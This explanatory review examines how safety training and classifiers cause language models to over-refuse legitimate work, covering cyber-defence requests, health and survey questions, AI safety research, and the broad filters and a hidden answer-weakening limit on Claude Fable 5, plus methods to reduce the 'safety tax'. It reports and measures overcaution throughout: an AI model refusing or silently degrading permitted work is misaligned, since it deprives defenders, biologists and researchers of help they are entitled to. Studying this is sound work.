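People who defend computer systems have to study attacks, so their requests sound like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. These requests all came from a sanctioned event and are a better sample of real work than prompts written for a benchmark.

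The team tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the blue team (the defenders) or some other sign of authorisation, and 11.6% of those that didn't. They refused 50% of requests that had both an attack word and a sign of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as suspect because attackers often make false ones. Alternatively, students may mention permission mainly when their request sounds harmful.

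To separate these explanations, the team removed the signs of authorisation from refused prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they retested only the refused prompts, some of that drop would have happened by chance, because models don't always respond the same way twice and retesting a refused prompt can only lower the count. Retesting the original prompts unchanged would show how much of the drop came from the new wording.

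The refusal counts are probably too high. The team detected refusals by searching responses for typical phrases. In a check of 200 responses, this method flagged 50% as refusals, while human raters flagged 35%. One of the phrases is "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. The error may therefore be largest for the tasks with the highest reported refusal rates, which were system hardening (making a system harder to attack) at 43.8% and malware analysis at 34.3%.

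Log analysis, by contrast, had no refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) attributes this to its lack of attack-like language. I would also expect this contrast if the detector were responding to words in the answers, though human raters confirmed many of the refusals.

Single words only partly explain refusals, however. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program given only the attack words and signs of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one given a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and attack words are only one sign of that closeness.

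Most of this work is not especially hard to grade. A student can check a hardened server against a published security standard, and run a malware sample in isolation to see whether the model described it correctly. So models seem to refuse these requests because they resemble attacks, not because the tasks are subtle. The refusals could still harm defenders, who have little time to rephrase a question during an attack.

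### Health questions and cultural knowledge

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless health prompts close to the boundary of what a model should answer. The prompts cover seven categories, including self-harm and medical misinformation, with several levels of ambiguity about the user's intent. Models optimised for safety often refused up to 80% of the prompts at the "Hard" level. Larger frontier models, including GPT-5, refused more than some smaller ones.

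"Hard" here means that the user's intent is difficult to judge. The nurse's question about a fatal dose could be hard in this sense and still have a standard answer. The 80% figure also comes from prompts generated automatically to be near the boundary, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary patients or clinicians are refused.

A refusal can also hide knowledge that the model still has. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. It classed 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign, such as how important family is. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

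Refusals became more common at each stage of training. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions was:

- 9.3% after training on example answers;
- 18.6% after training on pairs of better and worse answers;
- 35.7% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

The answers it did give became slightly more accurate over the same stages, so the training had not obviously damaged its knowledge.

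The researchers then looked inside the models. Even when a model declines in words, it has assigned a probability to each of the survey's answer options, and these probabilities give an average answer. The researchers scored that average against the real survey result:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / range of the scale

The hidden answers to sensitive questions that models refused were slightly closer to the survey average than the answers they gave freely, with mean scores of 0.718 and 0.690. On a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2 when the survey average is 3.5 scores 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. Zahraei and colleagues use the term "alignment veto" to mean that training blocks an answer the model has already formed. When they removed the internal signal associated with refusal, the models gave the blocked answer.

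The difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and the refused and answered questions were different. The advantage in average scores also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. It is safer to conclude that the model still had the knowledge it withheld than that this knowledge was better. The experiment that removed the refusal signal supports this conclusion more directly than the scores do.

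Some of these refusals may also be appropriate. Some prompts gave the model no identity, and declining to rate homosexuality on its own behalf is not necessarily a failure. Others asked how an average person from a country would respond. That is a factual question, so a researcher who wants to know what Algerians told pollsters has a much better reason to complain about a refusal.

The survey questions are delicate but easy to grade, because each has a published average. Accuracy scores can still miss the loss from refusals if they cover only the questions a model answers. For Palestine, the models had both the highest accuracy and the highest refusal rate on sensitive questions, 35.2%. An evaluator who ignored refusals would conclude that the models served Palestinians best. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and almost no extra refusals, so safety training doesn't inevitably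 cause this loss.

### Refusing to help with AI safety research

AI safety researchers face a similar problem to cyber defenders. To test whether a model can deceive people or evade monitoring, they may have to write prompts or code that encourage it to do so. A model that has learned to refuse anything resembling these behaviours could hinder work meant to prevent them.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports how often models refused single requests for help with code that had a clear AI safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused least often of any model the company had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but less than all older Claude models. The two share the same weights, so the extra refusals probably come from Fable 5's added safeguards.

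This is encouraging only for a narrow kind of request. The test covers code, which is relatively easy to check, and each request made its safety purpose clear, which real projects often don't. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay about the limits Anthropic first placed on AI development, asks where "frontier LLM development" ends and the rest of AI research, including much technical safety work, begins. The test doesn't cover advice on choosing experiments, and a researcher who asks for it may be closer to that boundary than one who wants help fixing a script.

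### Answering the safe part of a question

The main alternative to all-or-nothing refusal is what OpenAI calls safe completion, which it adopted with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model is trained to help as much as it safely can while leaving out dangerous details. Training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request sounds dangerous. For example, if a user asks how to culture a dangerous bacterium, the model might explain the biology and the safety rules without giving a procedure. OpenAI reported that this method made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than refusal training did.

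Later tests by others look less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused harmless health prompts more than some smaller models, and GPT-5.5 refused over half of RefusalBench's benign prompts. But a provider's filter can block a request before the model can give a safe completion. In the agent tests by Wintermute and colleagues, GPT-5.5's own refusals affected only 4% of legitimate tasks. This is consistent with the method working well inside the model while the filter undoes much of the benefit, but it isn't proof, because the filter had already removed many of the tasks the model was most likely to refuse.

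Safe completions are also hard to score on benchmarks that divide responses into answers and refusals. BioTIER's graders count a response as a refusal if it offers only general or related information instead of what the user asked for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule and reports a score of 64.6% for the Beam model on BioTIER's dangerous prompts. A safe completion therefore counts in a model's favour when the request is dangerous and against it when the request is harmless. The penalty on harmless requests is fair when the user needed the missing detail, but it gives no credit for general information that may have been enough.

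Weidener and colleagues separately recorded partial answers, which dealt with the task but left out something substantive. These made up 15.8% of responses across all prompts and 64.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to dual-use prompts. The researchers have not yet graded these answers for usefulness or danger. Some may contain nearly everything a scientist needs, while others may be little better than a refusal.

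Partial answers are also harder for users to judge than refusals. A toxicologist knows to look elsewhere after a refusal, but may not notice that a fluent plan is missing a step until an experiment fails, unless the omission is disclosed.

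## What was lost when Anthropic put broad filters on Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on June 9, 2026. The two have the same weights, so if they score differently on the same test, the likely cause is Fable 5's safeguards rather than a difference in training. Such a clean comparison is unusual because refusal training changes a model's weights, and outsiders rarely see how the model would have performed without it.

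Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, so independent testers could run only Fable 5 and couldn't observe the loss directly. They could still compare Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answered flagged requests, and count how often the filters fired.

### How the filters worked

At launch, Anthropic ran classifiers on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). A fourth safeguard, against frontier AI development, was at first hidden from users.

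The models' system card describes a two-stage screen for cyber misuse. A probe screened all traffic by reading Fable 5's internal activations. When it flagged an exchange, a separate language model reviewed it, and the two results together determined whether to block it. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agentic tasks because those allow the most widespread abuse. It chose to block dual-use security work as well as outright attacks.

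When a filter flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 took over. The API blocked the request by default and returned no answer, although developers could switch on a fallback. A block could also come well into a task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the cyber filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

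Anthropic intended those blocks, but they also show how much some legitimate users lost. On ExploitBench, which divides an attack into 16 capabilities, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. A security engineer who builds exploits to decide which bugs to fix first loses the same capability as a criminal does.

### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology

Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it made the classifiers much broader for Fable 5 because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research and had evidence that its models could now do real scientific work.

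Part of that evidence came from a test on adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos 5 for this task, yet Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at it. The skill is useful for gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

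A second exercise came closer to open-ended research. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

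The exercise gives some idea of what biologists could have lost because of the filters, but it doesn't measure the actual loss, because no team worked with Opus 4.8, which might have done nearly as well.

Timing was another reason the biology filter was so broad. In its August post about the biology safeguards, Anthropic describes requests as lying on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use work in between. Because a classifier makes mistakes, the company sets the boundary some way into the benign side and accepts that requests in this safety margin will trigger the classifier. A precise classifier needs only a thin margin, but building one takes many rounds of writing rules, training and testing. Anthropic started with a margin that covered almost all of biology. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, including for the programmers and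 lawyers whom the biology filter would hardly affect.

### Fable 5's scores with and without filters

The summary of results in the system card gives scores for both models on only four tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair, harder set) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on the command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
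| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The filters lowered Fable 5's score by half a point or less on three of the four benchmarks. Terminal-Bench is different because some of its tasks resemble security work. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a filter fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

If the two models did equally well on the other 79.1% of trials, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the diverted ones, and the average loss there was

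3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points

That is much more than the 5.3 points by which Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 across the whole test. The stronger model may have had an especially large lead on the diverted tasks. Changing models halfway through may also hurt performance, since Opus 4.8 had to continue work it hadn't planned. The figure may also be partly due to chance. Mythos 5 had 445 trials, and if Fable 5 had as many, the 3.7-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors by the formula for independent samples.

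None of these four tests is about biology, where the filters fired most. Anthropic published biology scores for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The card does say that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 wherever its classifiers trigger, so the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of what a diverted biologist lost:

- 11.0 points on questions about patents (79.8% against 68.8%);
- 9.1 points on clinical conversations written by physicians (66.0% against 56.9%);
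- 8.2 points on working out what a molecule does from its structure (87.2% against 79.0%);
- 7.1 points on finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols (66.7% against 59.6%);
- 3.9 points on organic chemistry (90.1% against 86.2%);
- 1.1 points on analysing gene activity in single cells (59.3% against 58.2%).

The gaps aren't consistently larger on work that is harder to grade. The largest is on patent questions, whose answers anyone can look up. But all of these tests have an answer key or a written marking scheme, so they are weak evidence about work that has neither. Anthropic's scientists, who compared hypotheses in molecular biology without knowing which model wrote them, preferred Mythos 5's to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This suggests that the loss was large enough for experts to notice. It doesn't establish that the loss was larger on hypotheses than on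 the tests, because a preference rate isn't comparable with a gap in points.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and had access before launch, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. The two figures are compatible because most of the fallbacks in the index came from science questions, which are less common in ordinary use than in benchmarks.

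An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are affected. A 5% rate could mean that every user gets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 gets one every time. Because the filter covered nearly all of biology, the actual pattern was probably closer to the second case.

The filters had little effect on Fable 5's scores. It got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, even though the filters sent 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8. A 7-point lead overall means a lead of about 7.7 points on the questions Fable 5 answered itself. If its lead would have been as large on the rest, the filters lowered its score by 0.09 × 7.7 ≈ 0.7 points. Artificial Analysis would have ranked it first with or without the filters.

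Vals AI, another testing company, found a much larger effect when it counted every refusal as a failure. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports scores with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the scores under both methods. When refusals counted as failures, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The score on the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful tasks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

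The size of the GPQA drop makes it possible to estimate how many questions the filters caught. If accuracy was about the same on flagged and unflagged questions, the flagged share was

1 − 55.56 / 93.18 ≈ 40%

or about 80 of the 198 questions. These have multiple-choice answers, so they are about as easy to grade as science questions can be.

The two GPQA scores differ because researchers using Anthropic's app got an answer from Opus 4.8 to the flagged questions, usually a correct one, while programmers using the API with its default settings got no answer. The loss for app users looks tiny on GPQA partly because the test is so easy for current models. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's run, and Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it.

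The Vals Index has a different limitation. Fable 5's score drops by 0.22 points when refusals count as failures, but this measures only how much Opus 4.8 added as the fallback model, not how much better Fable 5 would have done without filters. If Fable 5 refused a task and Opus 4.8 then failed it, the task counts as a failure under both scoring methods.

### Why the Agents' Last Exam scores are hard to interpret

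Agents' Last Exam tests models on long professional tasks with checkable results. The tasks come from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helped fund it. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8.

It is tempting to conclude that the filters cost 5.2 points on the diverted tasks. But the filters didn't choose those tasks at random. They chose them by subject, and science tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. To measure the loss, the evaluators would have needed Mythos 5's pass rate on the same diverted tasks:

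loss = (pass rate without filters − pass rate with filters), both on the diverted tasks

If Mythos 5 would have passed 25% of the diverted tasks, the filters lowered the pass rate on those tasks by 7.4 points. But the diverted tasks may just have been harder, and if Mythos 5 would have passed only 17.6% of them, the filters didn't lower the pass rate at all.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a partial check on whether the diverted tasks were harder, because Anthropic's filters didn't affect it. It passed 23.8% in the comparison with Fable 5's untouched tasks and 24.0% in the comparison with the composite score. If the second figure covers all the tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the diverted tasks as on the others. The diverted tasks were then probably not much harder in general, which makes a real loss of several points more likely. But Claude and GPT models have different strengths, so a task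 that is average for one may be hard for the other.

The published numbers also don't fit together. If 35% of tasks went to Opus 4.8, the composite pass rate should be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 ≈ 21.0%

but the evaluators reported 22.0%, which would fit a share of about 15%. They may have counted refusals and diverted tasks in different ways. In either case, the composite put Fable 5 two points behind GPT-5.5.

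Even finding the diverted tasks took some work, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The same could happen in a company where one person runs the tool and sees the switch, but another relies on the answer without seeing it.

Another safety measure prevented some testing. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days to detect misuse and find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because they would have exposed its private questions.

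### An over-refusal rate of 0.01%

Before release, Anthropic tested how often its models refused requests that are sensitive but appropriate to answer. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% on Claude's website, compared with 0.35% and 0.49% for Opus 4.8. By this measure, Fable 5 was one of the least restrictive models the company had tested, but Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

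Both results can be right because they are based on different questions. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 areas of its usage policy and test whether a model overreacts to sensitive subjects such as violence. An ordinary question about cell biology is not sensitive in that way. The test also ran with model switching turned on and counted only prompts that the model "declined to engage with". If Opus 4.8 answered a diverted prompt, that presumably did not count as a refusal.

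On its website, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Fable 5 handled 98.51% of harmful requests safely there, compared with 96.94% through the API, but its over-refusal rate was 0.48 percentage points higher. One of the instructions told the model not to give drug users specific doses or combinations, even to reduce harm. Some of these users will take the drug anyway and could have used the advice. Its benefit is difficult to grade because it is an overdose that doesn't happen.

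People who used the model for biology noticed the filters without needing a benchmark. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi wrote that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent users to Opus 4.8. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The hidden limit on AI development

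The hidden limit on help with frontier AI development affected far fewer requests, about 0.03% of traffic, but caused much more controversy. Anthropic had introduced the limit for fear of speeding up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

The original system card, which Interconnects quotes, lists three possible ways to weaken the answers. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it. It could add a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could apply a small piece of extra training to change the model's behavior. The later version of the card adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress.

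Anthropic hid the limit for a practical reason. A visible safeguard takes time to make robust against probing, because people can see when they have triggered it and reword a request until the notice disappears. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", which allowed a quick launch with very few false positives.

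If that is right, the hidden limit did less direct damage than a visible filter would have, but outsiders had no way to check. A biologist who sees a fallback notice on a question about photosynthesis can complain, and Anthropic can correct the classifier. But an engineer who gets a poor answer about distributed computing doesn't know there is anything to report, so Anthropic would not hear about the false positives it most needed to know about.

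Critics argued that the harm also extended well beyond the affected requests. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, said he could not trust the model in his own field. His distrust is reasonable even when only 0.03% of requests get a weakened answer. If nothing marks those answers, anyone who works near the restricted subject has to wonder whether each disappointing answer was weakened. They may spend time checking good answers or stop using the model for that work, and the 0.03% figure doesn't account for either effect.

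Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limit would hold back AI work in cancer and Alzheimer's research. Anthropic said its target was narrow and most AI research should be unaffected, but without a notice, a medical researcher could not have found out whether the limit affected their work.

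Within two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback, but warned that users might see more false positives as a result while it refined the classifiers. It didn't say how many more. Willison welcomed the visible notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert wrote that the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

Later results suggest that the visible filter still allowed at least some AI research. In September, Vals AI tested the next version, Fable 5.1, on five tasks in which a model does research and development on language models by itself. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 32.10%. It could hardly have come first if weaker models had produced all its answers, although a benchmark task is much smaller than a frontier model's training run.

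### Stricter filters, then looser ones

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The model returned with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks, which makes it one of the few before-and-after tests of a safety measure by an outside group.

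After Claude Fable 5 was re-released with added safeguards, its pass rate on tasks that involve finding faults in a running system from its records fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its pass rate on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software barely changed, from 61.33% to 59.33%, and its score on a separate set of agentic tasks stayed flat, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor attributes the lost points to the safeguards, which is plausible, although the re-release may differ in other ways too.

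The fault-finding benchmark immediately showed a 19-point loss, which counts against the view that losses fall on subtle work and escape benchmarks. Diagnosing a fault takes judgement, but the benchmark still scored each attempt as a pass or a failure. A developer who looked only at the agentic tasks would have missed the loss.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filters. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The system now sent flagged requests to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

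The 85% figure helps show how often the original filter caught benign requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content. If it did, most of the fallbacks that disappeared had involved requests the company itself considered benign. Its everyday examples include interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course. A student can check an answer about the cell cycle in a textbook, and many lab results come with a reference range.

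At launch, the filters caught questions by subject, and many of those questions were elementary, which counts against the claim that only subtle work suffers. The loss on each elementary question was probably small, because Opus 4.8 can explain the cell cycle well. A count of fallbacks treats a student's question about the cell cycle the same as a pharmacologist's question about a new molecule, even though the pharmacologist may have lost far more.

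The update also meant that professional research made up a larger share of the remaining biology fallbacks. For example, if 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from everyday questions and 15 from professional research, removing only the everyday ones would cut the total by 85% and raise the research share from 15% to 100%. The actual shift was surely less complete, but clearly in the same direction. For professional work that still triggers a fallback, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users more permissive safeguards.

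### What the filters still blocked in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Vals AI tested it with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench runs (8.6%) needed a fallback. Anthropic reported 20.9% for Fable 5 in June. The drop suggests that the cyber filters had become more precise, but the two testers may have used different setups, and the model had also changed.

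The filters were still very active on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks needed a fallback. Judging by its name, the benchmark tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% (60 tasks) with this help and 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted assisted tasks as failures. It therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). As with Agents' Last Exam, part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks. But the results on SRE Bench and Mercor's fault-finding tasks both suggest that the filters interfere with people who keep computer systems running, most of whom have nothing to do with attacks.

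Even legal work was slightly affected. Counting assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on a legal research test from 55.29% to 54.33%. It also lowered the model's Vals Index score from 67.87% to 66.85%, a larger drop than the 0.22 points in June. The larger drop doesn't show that the filters had become stricter, because the mix of tests and the fallback models may also have changed.

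Meanwhile, users had begun to lose less when a filter diverted them to a fallback model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists several tests on which Opus 5 beat Fable 5, including two of office work, so a user whose ordinary business question is mistakenly diverted may now lose little or nothing. Anthropic says Opus 5's cyber rules match Fable 5's except that they permit some work on vulnerabilities in source code. In biology, though, Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback because it is less capable there, so the loss to a professional biologist is deliberate.

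Biologists were still blocked often. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs on the company's benchmarks. Fable 5.1 refused every long task and nearly all tasks on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio could not say precisely how much better the model was than Opus 5, because it had so few answers to compare and the problems answered were unrepresentative. It did find examples of better reasoning. In one, both models noticed that duplicate samples would distort a result, but only Fable 5.1 removed them.

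The pattern of refusals gives the concentration claim some support. Fable 5.1 counted the genetic differences between a sample and a reference, which is easy to check, but often refused to interpret what a person's variants meant for disease or drug response, which takes more judgement. However, it also helped users choose statistical tests and design methods, where experts can disagree, and it never refused a task on zebrafish or mice. A filter triggered by human genetics and pathogens would produce most of this pattern, regardless of how hard the work is to grade.

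Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. In a typical case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (short pieces of text) before the refusal. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. A researcher who hasn't set up a fallback loses this work as well as the answer.

Refusal rates also depended on the harness, the software around the model. On a benchmark for analysing gene activity across a slice of tissue, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of tasks in Claude Code and 49.3% of the same tasks in another harness, Pi. Opus 5, by contrast, had refused more often in Claude Code on the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

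## Does safety training make answers worse when the model does answer?

Safety training can make a model's answers worse even on harmless requests, because it changes weights that other skills depend on. Researchers have measured large losses from safety training on mathematics and science questions. In role-play, creative writing and advice, they have found weaknesses that safety training might explain, but they have not separated its effects from those of other training.

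### How safety training affects other skills

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which shows how each weight affects the error on the current examples, to move the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest. In safety training, the examples are mostly harmful requests paired with refusals or careful answers, and nothing in the calculation protects other skills. If some of the weights that make refusals more likely also help with algebra, a step that improves refusals can make the model worse at algebra.

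For small steps, the effect is roughly

change in algebra error ≈ −(step size) × (safety gradient · algebra gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, 4) and an algebra gradient of (−1, 0). The product is −3, so each safety step raises the algebra error by three times the step size.

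Sun and colleagues try to reduce the safety tax with orthogonal gradient projection. Their method calculates gradients on a small set of examples of general skills, such as reasoning and coding, and removes the part of each safety step that lies along those gradients. In the two-weight example, the safety step shrinks from (3, 4) to (0, 4). The algebra error then stays about the same, and the step still achieves 16/25, or 64%, of the original improvement in safety.

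The method protects only the skills that the general examples cover. These examples don't need an answer key, because the program only calculates how well the model predicts their text. A developer could therefore include transcripts of good counselling, but a model that predicts them well may still give poor advice.

Sun and colleagues attribute only part of the tax to conflicting gradients. They also mention poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals. The style of the safety examples may matter too. If they all contain brief reasoning and cautious wording, the model may learn to think less about math problems or to hedge when it knows the answer.

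### Large losses in mathematics and science

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They made two versions of one such model, s1.1-32B, each with five training passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They trained one on DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed piece of reasoning leads straight to a refusal, and the other on SafeChain, in which the reasoning is long.

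| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 are sets of math problems. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score by 31 points, to below the score of the ordinary model that s1.1-32B was built from. SafeChain lowered the average by 7 points, and the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

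The 7-point loss is less certain than the 31-point one. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. By the formula for independent samples, only the fall on MATH500 is significant by itself, at about 2.2 standard errors, though the fact that all three scores fell is some further evidence of a real loss.

The drop in scores also varied between models. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 1 point and that of LIMO-32B by 8 points. It did not make LIMO-32B any safer, as the model's share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

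These experiments were harsher than ordinary safety training because every training example was a harmful question. In the open training mix for the Olmo 3 models, only about 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, or 7%, concern safety. A model trained only on refusals may start to refuse mathematics problems or stop thinking too early. Either would be scored as wrong, so some of the measured decline may not come from worse reasoning.

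### How much of the loss better methods recover

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that unfamiliar text caused much of the damage. Safety examples usually come from another model or from human writers, so the model has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. They had the model rewrite each example in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten version. They tried this with s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model that averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training.

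| Safety dataset | Average after original examples | Average after rewritten examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |

The model still ended up 9 to 16 points below where it started. With DirectRefusal, the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, so part of the recovery came with reduced safety. In further tests, reasoning got worse as the researchers added more of the original data and better as they raised the share of rewritten data, which supports their explanation. They also found that ten examples were enough to teach effective refusals, so much of the training in these experiments may have been unnecessary.

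One of their scores supports the suspicion that the tax is partly a failure to answer. After training on R1-ACT, the model got 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. A model that had only forgotten the subject should do no worse than guessing, so this one probably often failed to produce a recognisable answer.

Gradient projection has also had some success. Sun and colleagues report that it raised the average gain under a standard two-stage pipeline from 34.0% to 42.7% on a Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% on a Llama model. These averages appear to combine tests of safety and general ability, so they don't show how much of the tax the method removed.

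A different team, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined projection with reinforcement learning. The model earns rewards for recognising harmful intent, keeping its reasoning and answer harmless, making the two consistent and offering useful advice when it refuses. It also practises mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. When a safety step would harm this practice, the method removes the conflicting part. The researchers report that this effectively eliminated the tax on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and reduced over-refusal. They define the tax as

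tax = max(0, score before − score after)

so it is zero whenever the overall reasoning score holds steady or rises.

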